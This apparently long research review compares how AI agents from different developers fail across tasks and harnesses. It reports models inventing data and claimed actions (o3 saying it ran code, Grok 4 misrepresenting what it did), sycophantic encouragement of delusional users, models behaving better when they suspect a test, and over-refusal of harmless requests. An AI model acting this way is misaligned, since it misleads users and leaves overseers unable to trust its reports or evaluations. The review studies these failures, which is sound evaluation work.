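If agents fail in ways characteristic of their model or developer, related agents should have more failures in common. Huang and colleagues found that four of nine related pairs of agents shared at least one failure group, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs. Nine pairs chosen at random would include four or more that share a group about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the same agents appear in several pairs.

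Only three of the nine pairs compare different versions of a model. They compare GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, which are all available at the same time, so they cannot show what happens when a developer replaces a model with its successor. One of these pairs shares two groups, another shares one, and the third shares none. The other six pairs compare Claude Sonnet 5 in four harnesses. One of them shares two groups, another shares one, and four share none. If only runs that finished in time count, one shared group remains.

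This is only weak evidence that the same model makes mostly different errors in different harnesses. One harness produced 105 failures and the others only 30 to 40 each, and most groups contain a single failure, so there were few chances for an overlap.

The other 181 pairs are also an imperfect comparison group. They are all the remaining pairs among the 20 agents that had any failures, so they include true relatives, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The nine related pairs also all started from the same four tasks, which may by itself have made shared errors more likely.

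A smaller test compared how often agents failed on identical tasks. Over 18 attempts each, failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Failure rates did not clearly differ between older and newer versions of Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GLM, but 18 attempts each are too few to rule out a difference.

### Named signatures for Claude, o3 and Gemini

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* bases its failure signatures on 70 consulting tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed. Human experts graded the results and explained their grades, and Claude Opus 4.5 tagged the failures they mentioned. The table shows how many of the 70 tasks got each tag.

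| Failure | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up data | 17 | 48 | 16 |
| Errors that spread through a calculation | 37 | 38 | 21 |
| Irrelevant material | 10 | 28 | 21 |
| Missing section | 16 | 25 | 16 |
| Files not read | 3 | 27 | 4 |
| Missed a trap in the source documents | 10 | 24 | 13 |
| Technical failure | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| False citation | 11 | 7 | 5 |

The study describes Claude as failing "by breadth", o3 "by imprecision" and Gemini "by system collapse". Claude's made-up data stands out most, at almost three times the count of either other model. The evidence for o3's label is weak, because Claude had calculation errors in one more task than o3 did, and the gap in false citations is only four tasks. Gemini had technical failures in only four more tasks than the next-highest model.

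In several separate responses, however, Gemini wrote the same faulty command for creating a table in a Word document. The study attributes this technical error to a gap in what Gemini learned about the software library it was using. If so, the error should recur whenever a task needs that command, whatever the task's subject.

The tags are not very reliable. When the study also tagged the experts' comments with a simple text-matching program, the two methods agreed, on average, on about a third of the tags that either assigned (a Jaccard index of 0.339). The counts also combine all 70 tasks, although the agents' results depended heavily on the kind of task. Claude averaged 65.0 out of 100 on problems where it had to work out which quantities to calculate, but 12.8 on reports with a strict structure. Gemini averaged 19.5 on the problems and 68.0 on the reports. The totals don't show whether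 Claude made up data on every kind of task or mainly on those where it scored badly.

The largest doubt comes from the rerun in which o3's count of unread files fell from 20 to 3. Some passages in the study's appendices describe fabrication as o3's signature and give 42 attempts per agent instead of 70, so they seem to describe an earlier round. If so, the agent with fabrication as its signature changed from o3 to Claude between rounds.

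Unread files could explain both results. o3 often failed to read its files in the earlier round, and Claude often failed to read its files in the later one. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, all twelve models usually misled the reader when they left files unopened. Each agent in the consulting study also worked through its own developer's interface, so the difficulty with files may have come from the setup as much as from the model. A fair test would give all three agents the same way of opening files and count made-up data only on tasks where the agent had read its files.

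## Failures that all models share, and failures caused by the setting

Failures that every model shares are common, and so are failures that appear only in a particular harness. An observer has to rule out both explanations before attributing a failure to a model's character.

### The same kinds of failure in different models

Models can share the same kinds of failure and still differ greatly in how often they fail. The four patterns that Roig found, such as acting on guesses and getting distracted by irrelevant data, appeared in models of very different ability. On the full benchmark, the weakest of the three models succeeded in 58.5% of trials and the strongest in 92.2%.

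Roig's method may have made the models look somewhat more alike than they are, because Roig read the trajectories one model at a time and checked whether the patterns from one model also appeared in the others. All three models ran in the same harness, which allowed one tool call per step and at most 20 steps, so those limits may have caused some of the breakdowns under load.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* gives failure rates for three stronger models, each run in both its developer's own harness and a common one, Terminus-2. The table shows the percentage of trajectories with each failure. All the trajectories are failed attempts at hard tasks from 45 benchmarks, and one trajectory can contain several types of failure.

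| Model | Harness | Wrong fact | Faulty algorithm | Failed hidden tests | Nothing delivered | Blocked by environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 27.3 | 20.2 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminus-2 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 26.4 | 22.5 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus-2 | 23.2 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 25.0 | 17.7 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
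| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus-2 | 24.5 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 4.1 |

The two most common failures vary little between developers. Wrong facts appear in 23% to 27% of trajectories and faulty algorithms in 15% to 23%. The clearest candidate for a developer-specific trait is Gemini's tendency to deliver nothing, which it did most often of the three in both kinds of harness. Human readers also noticed that Gemini often started with a correct answer and then dropped it because of something it found online.

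The labels are only moderately reliable. Agreement between two panels of human annotators was 0.66 on a sample of about 200 trajectories, where 0 is chance. The judge that labeled the full set was Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, and its agreement with the humans was 0.51. For the categories that the audit reports separately, the average was 0.61. Random labeling mistakes make groups look more similar, so the true differences between the models may be somewhat larger than those in the table.

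Some shared failures came from faulty tasks rather than from the agents. Human reviewers checked the hardest tasks and rejected about a third as broken. In one programming task, 14 runs from five combinations of model and harness failed with identical output because the test looked for a module name that wasn't in the instructions. In several other tasks, all 16 combinations gave the same answer, which was marked wrong but turned out to be correct.

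Failed runs can also look alike across models from beginning to end. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai et al., 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT models on 88 puzzles that require working out how a compiled program behaves and recovering a hidden string. In all nine models, successful runs moved from reading the program to writing a script that solved the puzzle, while failed runs kept rereading the program. When a successful run was paired at random with a failed one, the failed run repeated its commands more often in about 68% to 74% of pairs, ignoring ties.

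This looping may be more a result of failure than a cause. Failed runs lasted six to eight times as long as successful ones, and an agent that doesn't understand a program can do little except look at it again. On the harder puzzles, agents recognized the program's main algorithm in 76% of successful runs but only 46% of failed ones. Any of the nine models would probably have looped in much the same way, so seeing one do it is weak evidence that the habit is particular to that model.

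### When models give the same wrong answer

Questions with known answers allow a more exact test of whether models fail alike. Simply counting how often two models get the same questions right or wrong would be misleading, because accurate models often agree by chance. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%.

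Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that subtracts this expected agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models' results match on 91% of the questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both models are wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of 1%. Goel and colleagues refine the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include the probability each model gave to each option. By this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes.

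Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compare pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger collection of 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

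In the first collection, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered far more there, as two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13.5 points more than two average models. In the second collection, a shared developer mattered slightly more than high accuracy, adding about 7 points compared with about 5.

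However, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which can make models agree more often than random choice would predict. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took each pair among 38 models and used the other 36 to estimate how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong answer. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than this estimate predicts.

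Tieman and Markou also tested whether models that write differently fail differently. They measured differences in writing by compressing models' answers to open-ended prompts together and separately, since texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after adjustments for accuracy and similarity of meaning. But the correlation was only −0.22, so the writing style that models tend to keep across tasks only weakly predicts which errors they will make.

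Smaller studies also suggest that models from different developers make similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. The errors of leading models from different developers correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. That figure probably overstates their similarity, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

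Other results seem to contradict these. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even the most accurate models gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions in one large benchmark. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12), although those of several other models were closely correlated.

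Much of the conflict disappears if we separate which questions a model misses from which wrong answer it gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions at least one of 15 models was right, so they rarely all missed the same question. But the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%.

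Errors in the answer key can make models appear to share a mistake here too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question that every model in the study answered with D, although the official answer is B. The models may share a common misconception, or the key may be wrong.

All of these studies asked models for answers or judgments, not to act over many steps, so they provide little evidence about whether agents share habits such as giving unearned discounts. They do matter for interpreting counts of agents' failures, because many of those counts come from a model judge. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. The effect was larger for some models from the judge's own developer. A GPT judge might therefore miss more of GPT's errors than of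 Claude's, making the two families look more different than they are.

### Unclear tasks

An agent with vague instructions has to guess what the user wants, and it may guess differently each time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* compared clear requests, such as scheduling a 30-minute design review with Bob at a given time, with vague ones like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". When agents repeated a task, the details they gave their tools, such as search terms and dates, overlapped by 72% on average for clear requests, compared with 52% for vague ones.

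The study expresses this difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A d of 0.74 means that a randomly chosen clear task would have a higher overlap than a randomly chosen vague one about 70% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve. For the choice of model, the study uses eta squared, the share of all variation that lies between the models' averages, which was 0.08 and not statistically significant. The study concludes that clear wording matters more than the choice of model by comparing these figures.

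But the two numbers are on different scales. With 4 vague tasks out of 19, a d of 0.74 also corresponds to about 8% of the variation, so the two effects are nearly the same size. The effect of clarity is easier to detect because it is a single comparison between two groups, while the effect of the model is spread over several.

The conclusion also reverses for the order in which agents used their tools. The model accounted for 15% of the variation in order, which was significant, and clarity for about 5% by the same conversion. Variation in tool order also mattered more for success than variation in the details, which had no clear effect. Agents succeeded 90% of the time in the half of the cases where tool order was more consistent and 61% in the other half. Much of the difference between models came from Llama 3.3 70B, which was less consistent than all the others.

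Llama also had the most trouble with vague tasks. Its consistency in tool order fell to 0.54 on them, while all the models from OpenAI and Anthropic stayed above 0.80. Both the vague wording and the model contributed to this gap, so a test with only clear tasks would have made Llama look more like the other models.

None of this measures whether the agents fail in the same way each time, because the study is about consistency, and an agent can consistently do the wrong thing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. It examines 20,574 real programming sessions and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misunderstood what the developer wanted, and 44% of those misunderstandings followed an instruction that left out something important.

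### One model in two harnesses

The same model can fail differently depending on the harness. People who read the *Harbor* trajectories found that GPT-5.4 was more prone to give up on hard tasks in Terminus-2 than in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Consistent with this, the share of trajectories in which GPT-5.4 delivered nothing rose from 1.4% in Codex to 4.9% in Terminus-2, and the share in which the environment blocked it rose from 3.5% to 9.3%.

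Terminus-2 has an agent plan, carry out the plan and finish, with no built-in stage for checking and correcting the work, which could explain why agents are more likely to stop there when they hit an obstacle. But blocked runs rose by only 1.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro when they were run in Terminus-2 instead of their own harnesses. The increase for GPT-5.4 therefore seems to come from the combination of model and harness, though its own harness, Codex, may also be unusually good at keeping it from stopping.

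Benkraouda and colleagues ran all their models in a third harness, where GPT-5.4 gave up in 24% of its failed runs, GPT-5 in 2%, and the programming model GPT-5.3 Codex in 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept going until it had used up its budget 95% of the time. Because the harness was the same, these differences must come mostly from the models. Giving up is also not a consistent trait of OpenAI models, since the rate ranged from 2% to 98% across three of them.

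Benkraouda and colleagues then told GPT-5.3 Codex to persist. It solved only 10% to 15% of the puzzles it had previously given up on, and many of the other runs now ended at the round limit. The instruction changed how the model failed much more than whether it failed. Someone who saw only the second set of runs would have concluded that the model tends to persist too long, rather than give up too early.

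*Harbor* finds that the model affects success rates much more than the harness does. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst of eight models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the gap of 0.087 between harnesses. But the eight include small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano. Among the three leading models, the gap was only 0.106, barely more than the gap between harnesses. For a buyer choosing between top models, the harness therefore matters nearly as much as the model.

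Real use also shows large differences between settings, but their cause is harder to identify. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents broke an explicit instruction in 49% of the episodes from command-line tools and 32% of those from code editors. Faulty code was more common in editors, at 23% compared with 8%. The two settings also differed in their users, projects and probably models, and most of the editor logs did not record which model was running.

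### How an agent's history can look like character

An agent's history is part of its setting, and the agent writes much of it. This can turn an accident into a habit in a few steps:

1. The agent happens to use an unusual phrase.
2. The harness saves the phrase in the agent's history or notes.
3. The model reads it before writing the next message, and is more likely to use it again because language models tend to continue the patterns in their context.
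4. Each repetition adds another copy, so the phrase makes up a growing share of what the model reads.
5. Older and more varied messages drop out of the context or shrink to a summary, and the phrase comes to dominate.

This is a plausible explanation for the catchphrases on the radio stations, though nobody tested it there by restarting a station.

Chance alone could make stations that run the same model seem obsessed with different catchphrases. Suppose a station's first two broadcasts use different catchphrases, A and B, and each later broadcast copies the phrase from a randomly chosen earlier one. If the third broadcast copies A, two of the three now contain A, so the fourth has a two-thirds chance of copying it. Over time, the share of broadcasts with A settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. In 40% of such stations, either A or B ends up in more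 than 80% of the broadcasts.

The history can also change a model's whole manner, which researchers call persona drift. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured the internal activity of three open-weight models as they played many characters. They found a main direction in this activity that tracks how close a model is to its usual role as a helpful assistant. In long simulated conversations, programming work kept the models close to that role, while emotional conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them away. Models that had moved away were more likely to take on other identities. Limiting how far the activity could move along that direction made the models behave more steadily.

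By this account, two copies of the same model could develop different characters if one spent its first week working on spreadsheets and the other spent it thinking about its own situation. However, the evidence comes from conversations, and agents that mostly work with tools may drift less.

Problems that persist within a single project are also weak evidence that a model has a characteristic way of failing. Tang and colleagues report that problems between developers and agents tended to continue from one session to the next in the same repository. The cause could be memory, an unclear project, a demanding developer or the use of the same model throughout.

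### When the setting amplifies a tendency

Supporters of the trait view can reasonably reply that a setting can amplify a tendency the model already has. Suppose, in the catchphrase calculation, that the model slightly prefers phrase A, so that three of its first four broadcasts use it. Phrase A then ends up in the majority at 87.5% of stations, and in more than 80% of broadcasts at about half of them. Phrase B reaches that share at fewer than 1% of stations. Feedback is still the main reason one phrase comes to dominate, but the model's preference now largely decides which one.

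Starting the same model fresh twenty times would show whether it has such a preference. If the stations split about evenly between the two phrases, the outcome is chance, but if nearly all favor A, the model already had the preference when it started.

Restarts show whether a model tends to develop a habit, but they don't show how much an existing habit depends on the history. That requires giving the same history to several models. For example, researchers could take the records of a station that had begun to campaign and of one that had stayed calm, and let Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each continue from both. They would also need each model to start with no history at all. The results would point to different causes:

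| Which continuations campaign | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every model with the campaigning history, none with the calm one | The history |
| Claude with either history or none, the other models never | The model |
| Claude with the campaigning history, no others | A tendency in Claude that the history brings out |

Szeider's experiment with swapped models, in which Grok 4 was more susceptible to an inherited history than GPT-5, is a small version of this. But it measured only the models' answers to a question, and their later actions could differ from those answers.

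A full version would need several histories of each kind, since any one may contain an odd event that triggers unusual behavior in a particular model. It would also need some histories rewritten in neutral wording. A model may continue its own old messages more readily than another model's because the style is familiar, and without the rewritten versions this would look like a difference in character.

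## Confabulation, sycophancy, blandness and moralizing compared by developer

Models running shops and radio stations have shown what can go wrong, but they rarely worked under the same conditions. Tests that give many models the same questions or scenarios compare developers more directly. Most are quizzes or conversations, though, so a model that rarely fails them may still behave badly as an agent. Language models also do much of the scoring, and they often come from the developers being compared.

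### Confabulation

A quiz that counts only correct answers favors guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" never is. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, therefore separated wrong answers from refusals to answer. They asked 36 models 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no tools, and the instructions told them that declining was better than being wrong. The two main scores are:

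net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model got wrong, answered only partly or declined to answer. A model with 40 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 refusals has a net score of 10 and a hallucination rate of 50%.

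The table shows results from three periods, as rounded percentages of all questions except in the last column. Some figures are calculated from the published scores with these formulas. The 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues. The spring 2026 figures come from CodingFleet, a vendor's blog that copies them from other sites. The latest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of questions.

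| Period | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| Late 2025 | Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% |
| Spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
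| Autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

In the first two periods, the Claude models guessed least and the GPT models guessed most. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's first place to its low hallucination rate, and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI mainly to how much their models knew. By autumn 2026 that description no longer fit. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon mostly declined to answer in those cases, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%.

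OpenAI's newer models may guess less than Anthropic's. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a net score of 43 with 67% correct, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 but was not among the top three for correct answers, so it got at most about 65% right, and its hallucination rate can't have been much above 60%. xAI's models changed too, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in an Artificial Analysis ranking from the time of GPT-5.5.

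The questions that a more knowledgeable model still can't answer are harder, which may raise its hallucination rate. But Anthropic's own tests suggest that Claude's behavior has also changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, describes it as more accurate than Opus 4.8 but slightly more prone to making up facts. Opus 5 also sometimes stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

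Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers in the original test, so a Google model's first place could partly reflect bias. That risk is probably small, because the grader only compares a short answer, such as a date or a number, with the known one. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried.

OpenAI found the same contrast in 2025 with its own questions. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of OpenAI's questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and made more things up. This result made OpenAI's models look less honest, so a bias toward its own models can't explain it.

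But the contrast did not extend to every OpenAI model. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), where models describe people, places and other subjects, GPT-5-Mini declined to answer 49.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%. The same test shows that how often a model guesses depends only partly on how much it knows. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama made things up for 30% of subjects and Gemma for 59%.

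Tests that give no credit for declining can reverse the ranking. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that when the models answered from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. Claude's score may be low partly because it declined to guess. The gap was much smaller in the "grounding" part, where GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 69.0% and Claude 62.1%.

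### Made-up actions

An agent's false claims about what it has done often matter more to its owner than its other factual errors. In April 2025, the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no way to do so. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When users questioned a result, it tended to defend its false account, for example by blaming a copying mistake.

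Transluce then had another AI model hold many similar conversations with several OpenAI models. The reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, made false claims about running code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. One possible cause is that the reasoning models had no access to their reasoning from earlier turns. When asked how it got an answer, such a model has to reconstruct the method and may invent a plausible one. The difference between the two lines of models means that the problem was not characteristic of OpenAI's models in general, even in 2025.

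Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, can compare models from different developers on similar behavior. A researcher briefly describes a situation. An "auditor" model then plays the user, makes up tools and their results, and can go back to an earlier point to try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy. This is closer to agent work than a quiz is, because the tested model can take actions, although only in a simulated world.

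Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 such situations to compare recent models from several developers. Two auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran every situation once per model, and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored all 362 of a model's transcripts. Grok 4 deceived users most, repeatedly doing things nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting what it had done. In Petri's first comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for deceiving users, followed by Kimi K2 and Grok 4. Grok 4's high scores in both rounds are fairly good evidence that it tends to deceive users, but they come from the same tool and aren't evidence about xAI's later models.

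A model that invents fewer actions also doesn't necessarily invent fewer facts. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, or to invent the contents of its inputs. But it guessed more on factual questions. A score on a factual quiz is therefore not a reliable guide to whether an agent's reports can be trusted.

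An agent test supports this. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* found made-up data in far more reports from Claude Opus 4.6 than from o3 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and experts gave 22 of Opus 4.6's 70 reports the lowest possible mark for data integrity. But the next version, Claude Opus 4.7, had the lowest hallucination rate of the spring 2026 models in the table. Trouble opening files may explain much of Opus 4.6's poor result. The instructions may also matter, because the quiz invites the model to decline to answer, while a consulting report with missing data looks unfinished.

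### Sycophancy

Sycophancy tests differ in what they count. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model adopted a user's answer under pressure. Anthropic's audits count "unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas", which can occur without any disagreement, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

In its half of the 2025 exchange with OpenAI, Anthropic used long simulated conversations to compare GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of them except OpenAI's o3 were sycophantic to some degree. In the most serious cases, which involved simulated users with delusions, the models often began by expressing concern but started to encourage the user after a few turns. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most, so the two worst models came from different developers.

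Petri's first comparison shows a similar pattern. It scored sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 1 across 111 situations. Claude Opus 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at a little under 0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at about 0.007. The five Claude models tested therefore spanned almost the whole range of scores across all developers. The scores are low partly because few of the situations invite flattery, so only the differences between them are informative.

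More recent models do better. In the January 2026 round, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall and were about equally good. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, shows a much larger gap between their developers in a sycophancy test from April 2026:

| Model | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% |
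| GPT-4o | 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 does well in both tests, and Gemini Flash does badly in both, though each test used a different version of Flash. The evidence on OpenAI's models is less consistent. GPT-5.2 gave in about as often as Gemini 3 Pro, and more often than GPT-4o, which became notorious for flattery in 2025. Judging a developer by one model is risky, since the two Llama models were released together but their rates differ by 42 percentage points.

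*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports large differences in traits such as sycophancy among 18 models, although the models had become alike in reasoning. A language model scored the answers in this study too.

How sycophantic a model appears can depend as much on the topic as on the model. Anthropic searched real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to the results, which Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A benchmark made up of relationship questions would thus make Claude look nearly three times as sycophantic as one with Anthropic's mix of topics.

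*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on questions about relationships and measures "social sycophancy", the tendency to protect a person's self-image. It includes posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The eleven models protected the writer's self-image 45 percentage points more than human advisers did, on average. When the researchers presented a conflict once from each side, the models told both people they were in the right in 48% of cases. On this measure, flattery looks more like a common failure of chat models than one specific to any developer.

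Anthropic built Petri and its own models do well in it, so it matters which models judge the transcripts. The January 2026 round is more reliable because judges from three developers scored every transcript. Anthropic's audits for its system cards are weaker evidence on this point. For Claude Opus 4.8, two other Claude models conducted and scored about 2,600 simulated investigations. If all Claude models fail to recognize the same kind of flattery, these two would miss it. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see the results as neutral.

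Some models also suspect they are being tested and may behave better when they do. In the January round, recent Claude models voiced this suspicion much more often than Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.8 could easily tell Anthropic's fully simulated sessions from real ones when asked to rate how likely each was to be a test. Anthropic's experiments with the model's internal activity suggest that recognizing a test changed its behavior only modestly. Even so, this recognition could explain part of Claude's lead.

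Claude looks more compliant in agent settings than it does in these scores. Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 were still easy to persuade when they ran Anthropic's office shop, and in the simulated towns Claude Sonnet 4.6 voted for nearly every proposal, while the other models that voted were more critical. The towns measured agreement with fellow agents rather than with a user, and no rival model ran the office shop. Still, a low sycophancy rate in conversation does not show that an agent will refuse a request for a discount.

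### Blandness

Blandness can't distinguish one developer's models from another's if all models give the same generic answers. To test whether they do, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, at settings that allow plenty of variety. A program then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

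When a model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of about 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The average was about 0.81 between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from rival companies in different countries. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models gave 1,250 answers, most of them variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

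Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) seem to show the opposite in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They trained a classifier to identify whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right about 97% of the time on new texts, compared with 20% for guessing.

Both results can be true because a classifier can add up many differences that are each too small to affect overall similarity. Suppose there are 100 small habits, such as opening with a heading or using the word "overall". Model A shows each habit in 60% of its answers and model B in 40%, and the habits are independent. Two answers from model A will match on 52 habits on average, and an answer from A will match one from B on 48. A similarity score would barely separate the models. But a classifier that chooses A whenever an answer shows more than half of the habits would be right about 98% of the time.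 Real habits are not independent, so a classifier would need more of them to reach that accuracy, but a long text contains many.

Much of the difference is in presentation. In one example from *Feedback Forensics* (2025), models were asked what HTTP stands for. All of them answered correctly, but Gemini wrote more, and the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o used more bold text and emojis than the API version. A recognizable style therefore need not be shared by all of a developer's models, or even by all versions sold under the same model name.

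The models also differ somewhat in content, not only in presentation, because Sun and colleagues could still identify the source after another model had rewritten, translated or summarized the texts. They found it harder to tell apart four sizes of the same Qwen model, getting about 60% correct where guessing would give 25%, as would be expected if models in the same family share a style.

Models from different developers also resemble one another in the traits they express. Paper Notes' *Same Voice, Different Lab* summarizes a study in which a judge model decided which of two traits an answer showed, and ranked each model's traits from most to least typical. The rankings of different models correlated at 0.76 on average, and Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 were the closest pair at 0.91. But a correlation of rankings doesn't measure how strong each trait is, so warmth could rank above sarcasm for two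 models even if one is much warmer than the other.

None of these studies ranks developers by blandness. A classifier's ability to recognize a model doesn't measure this, because a model can be dull in a recognizable way, and a distinctive model can repeat itself endlessly. A direct test would count empty or generic answers to specific questions, like the grocery customer's question about cheese. Anthropic's audits include a related measure, evasiveness on controversial topics. Artificial Analysis now has a benchmark that scores 30 personality traits and measures 21 features of how models communicate. Either could provide such a ranking if it covered all the major developers.

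Chat tests also miss the most extreme repetition seen in agents. Jiang and colleagues had models write each answer without seeing their earlier ones, while the Gemini and Grok radio stations kept adding to a history full of their own phrases. To connect the two kinds of repetition, researchers would have to check whether the models that repeat themselves most across separate answers are also the first to develop a catchphrase in a long run.

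### Moralizing

Refusing a harmless request on moral grounds is often moralizing, unlike refusing a harmful one. Over-refusal tests therefore use requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. In one of the largest, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), models that refused harmful requests more often generally refused harmless ones more often too. The Claude models of that time were among those that refused both kinds most often.

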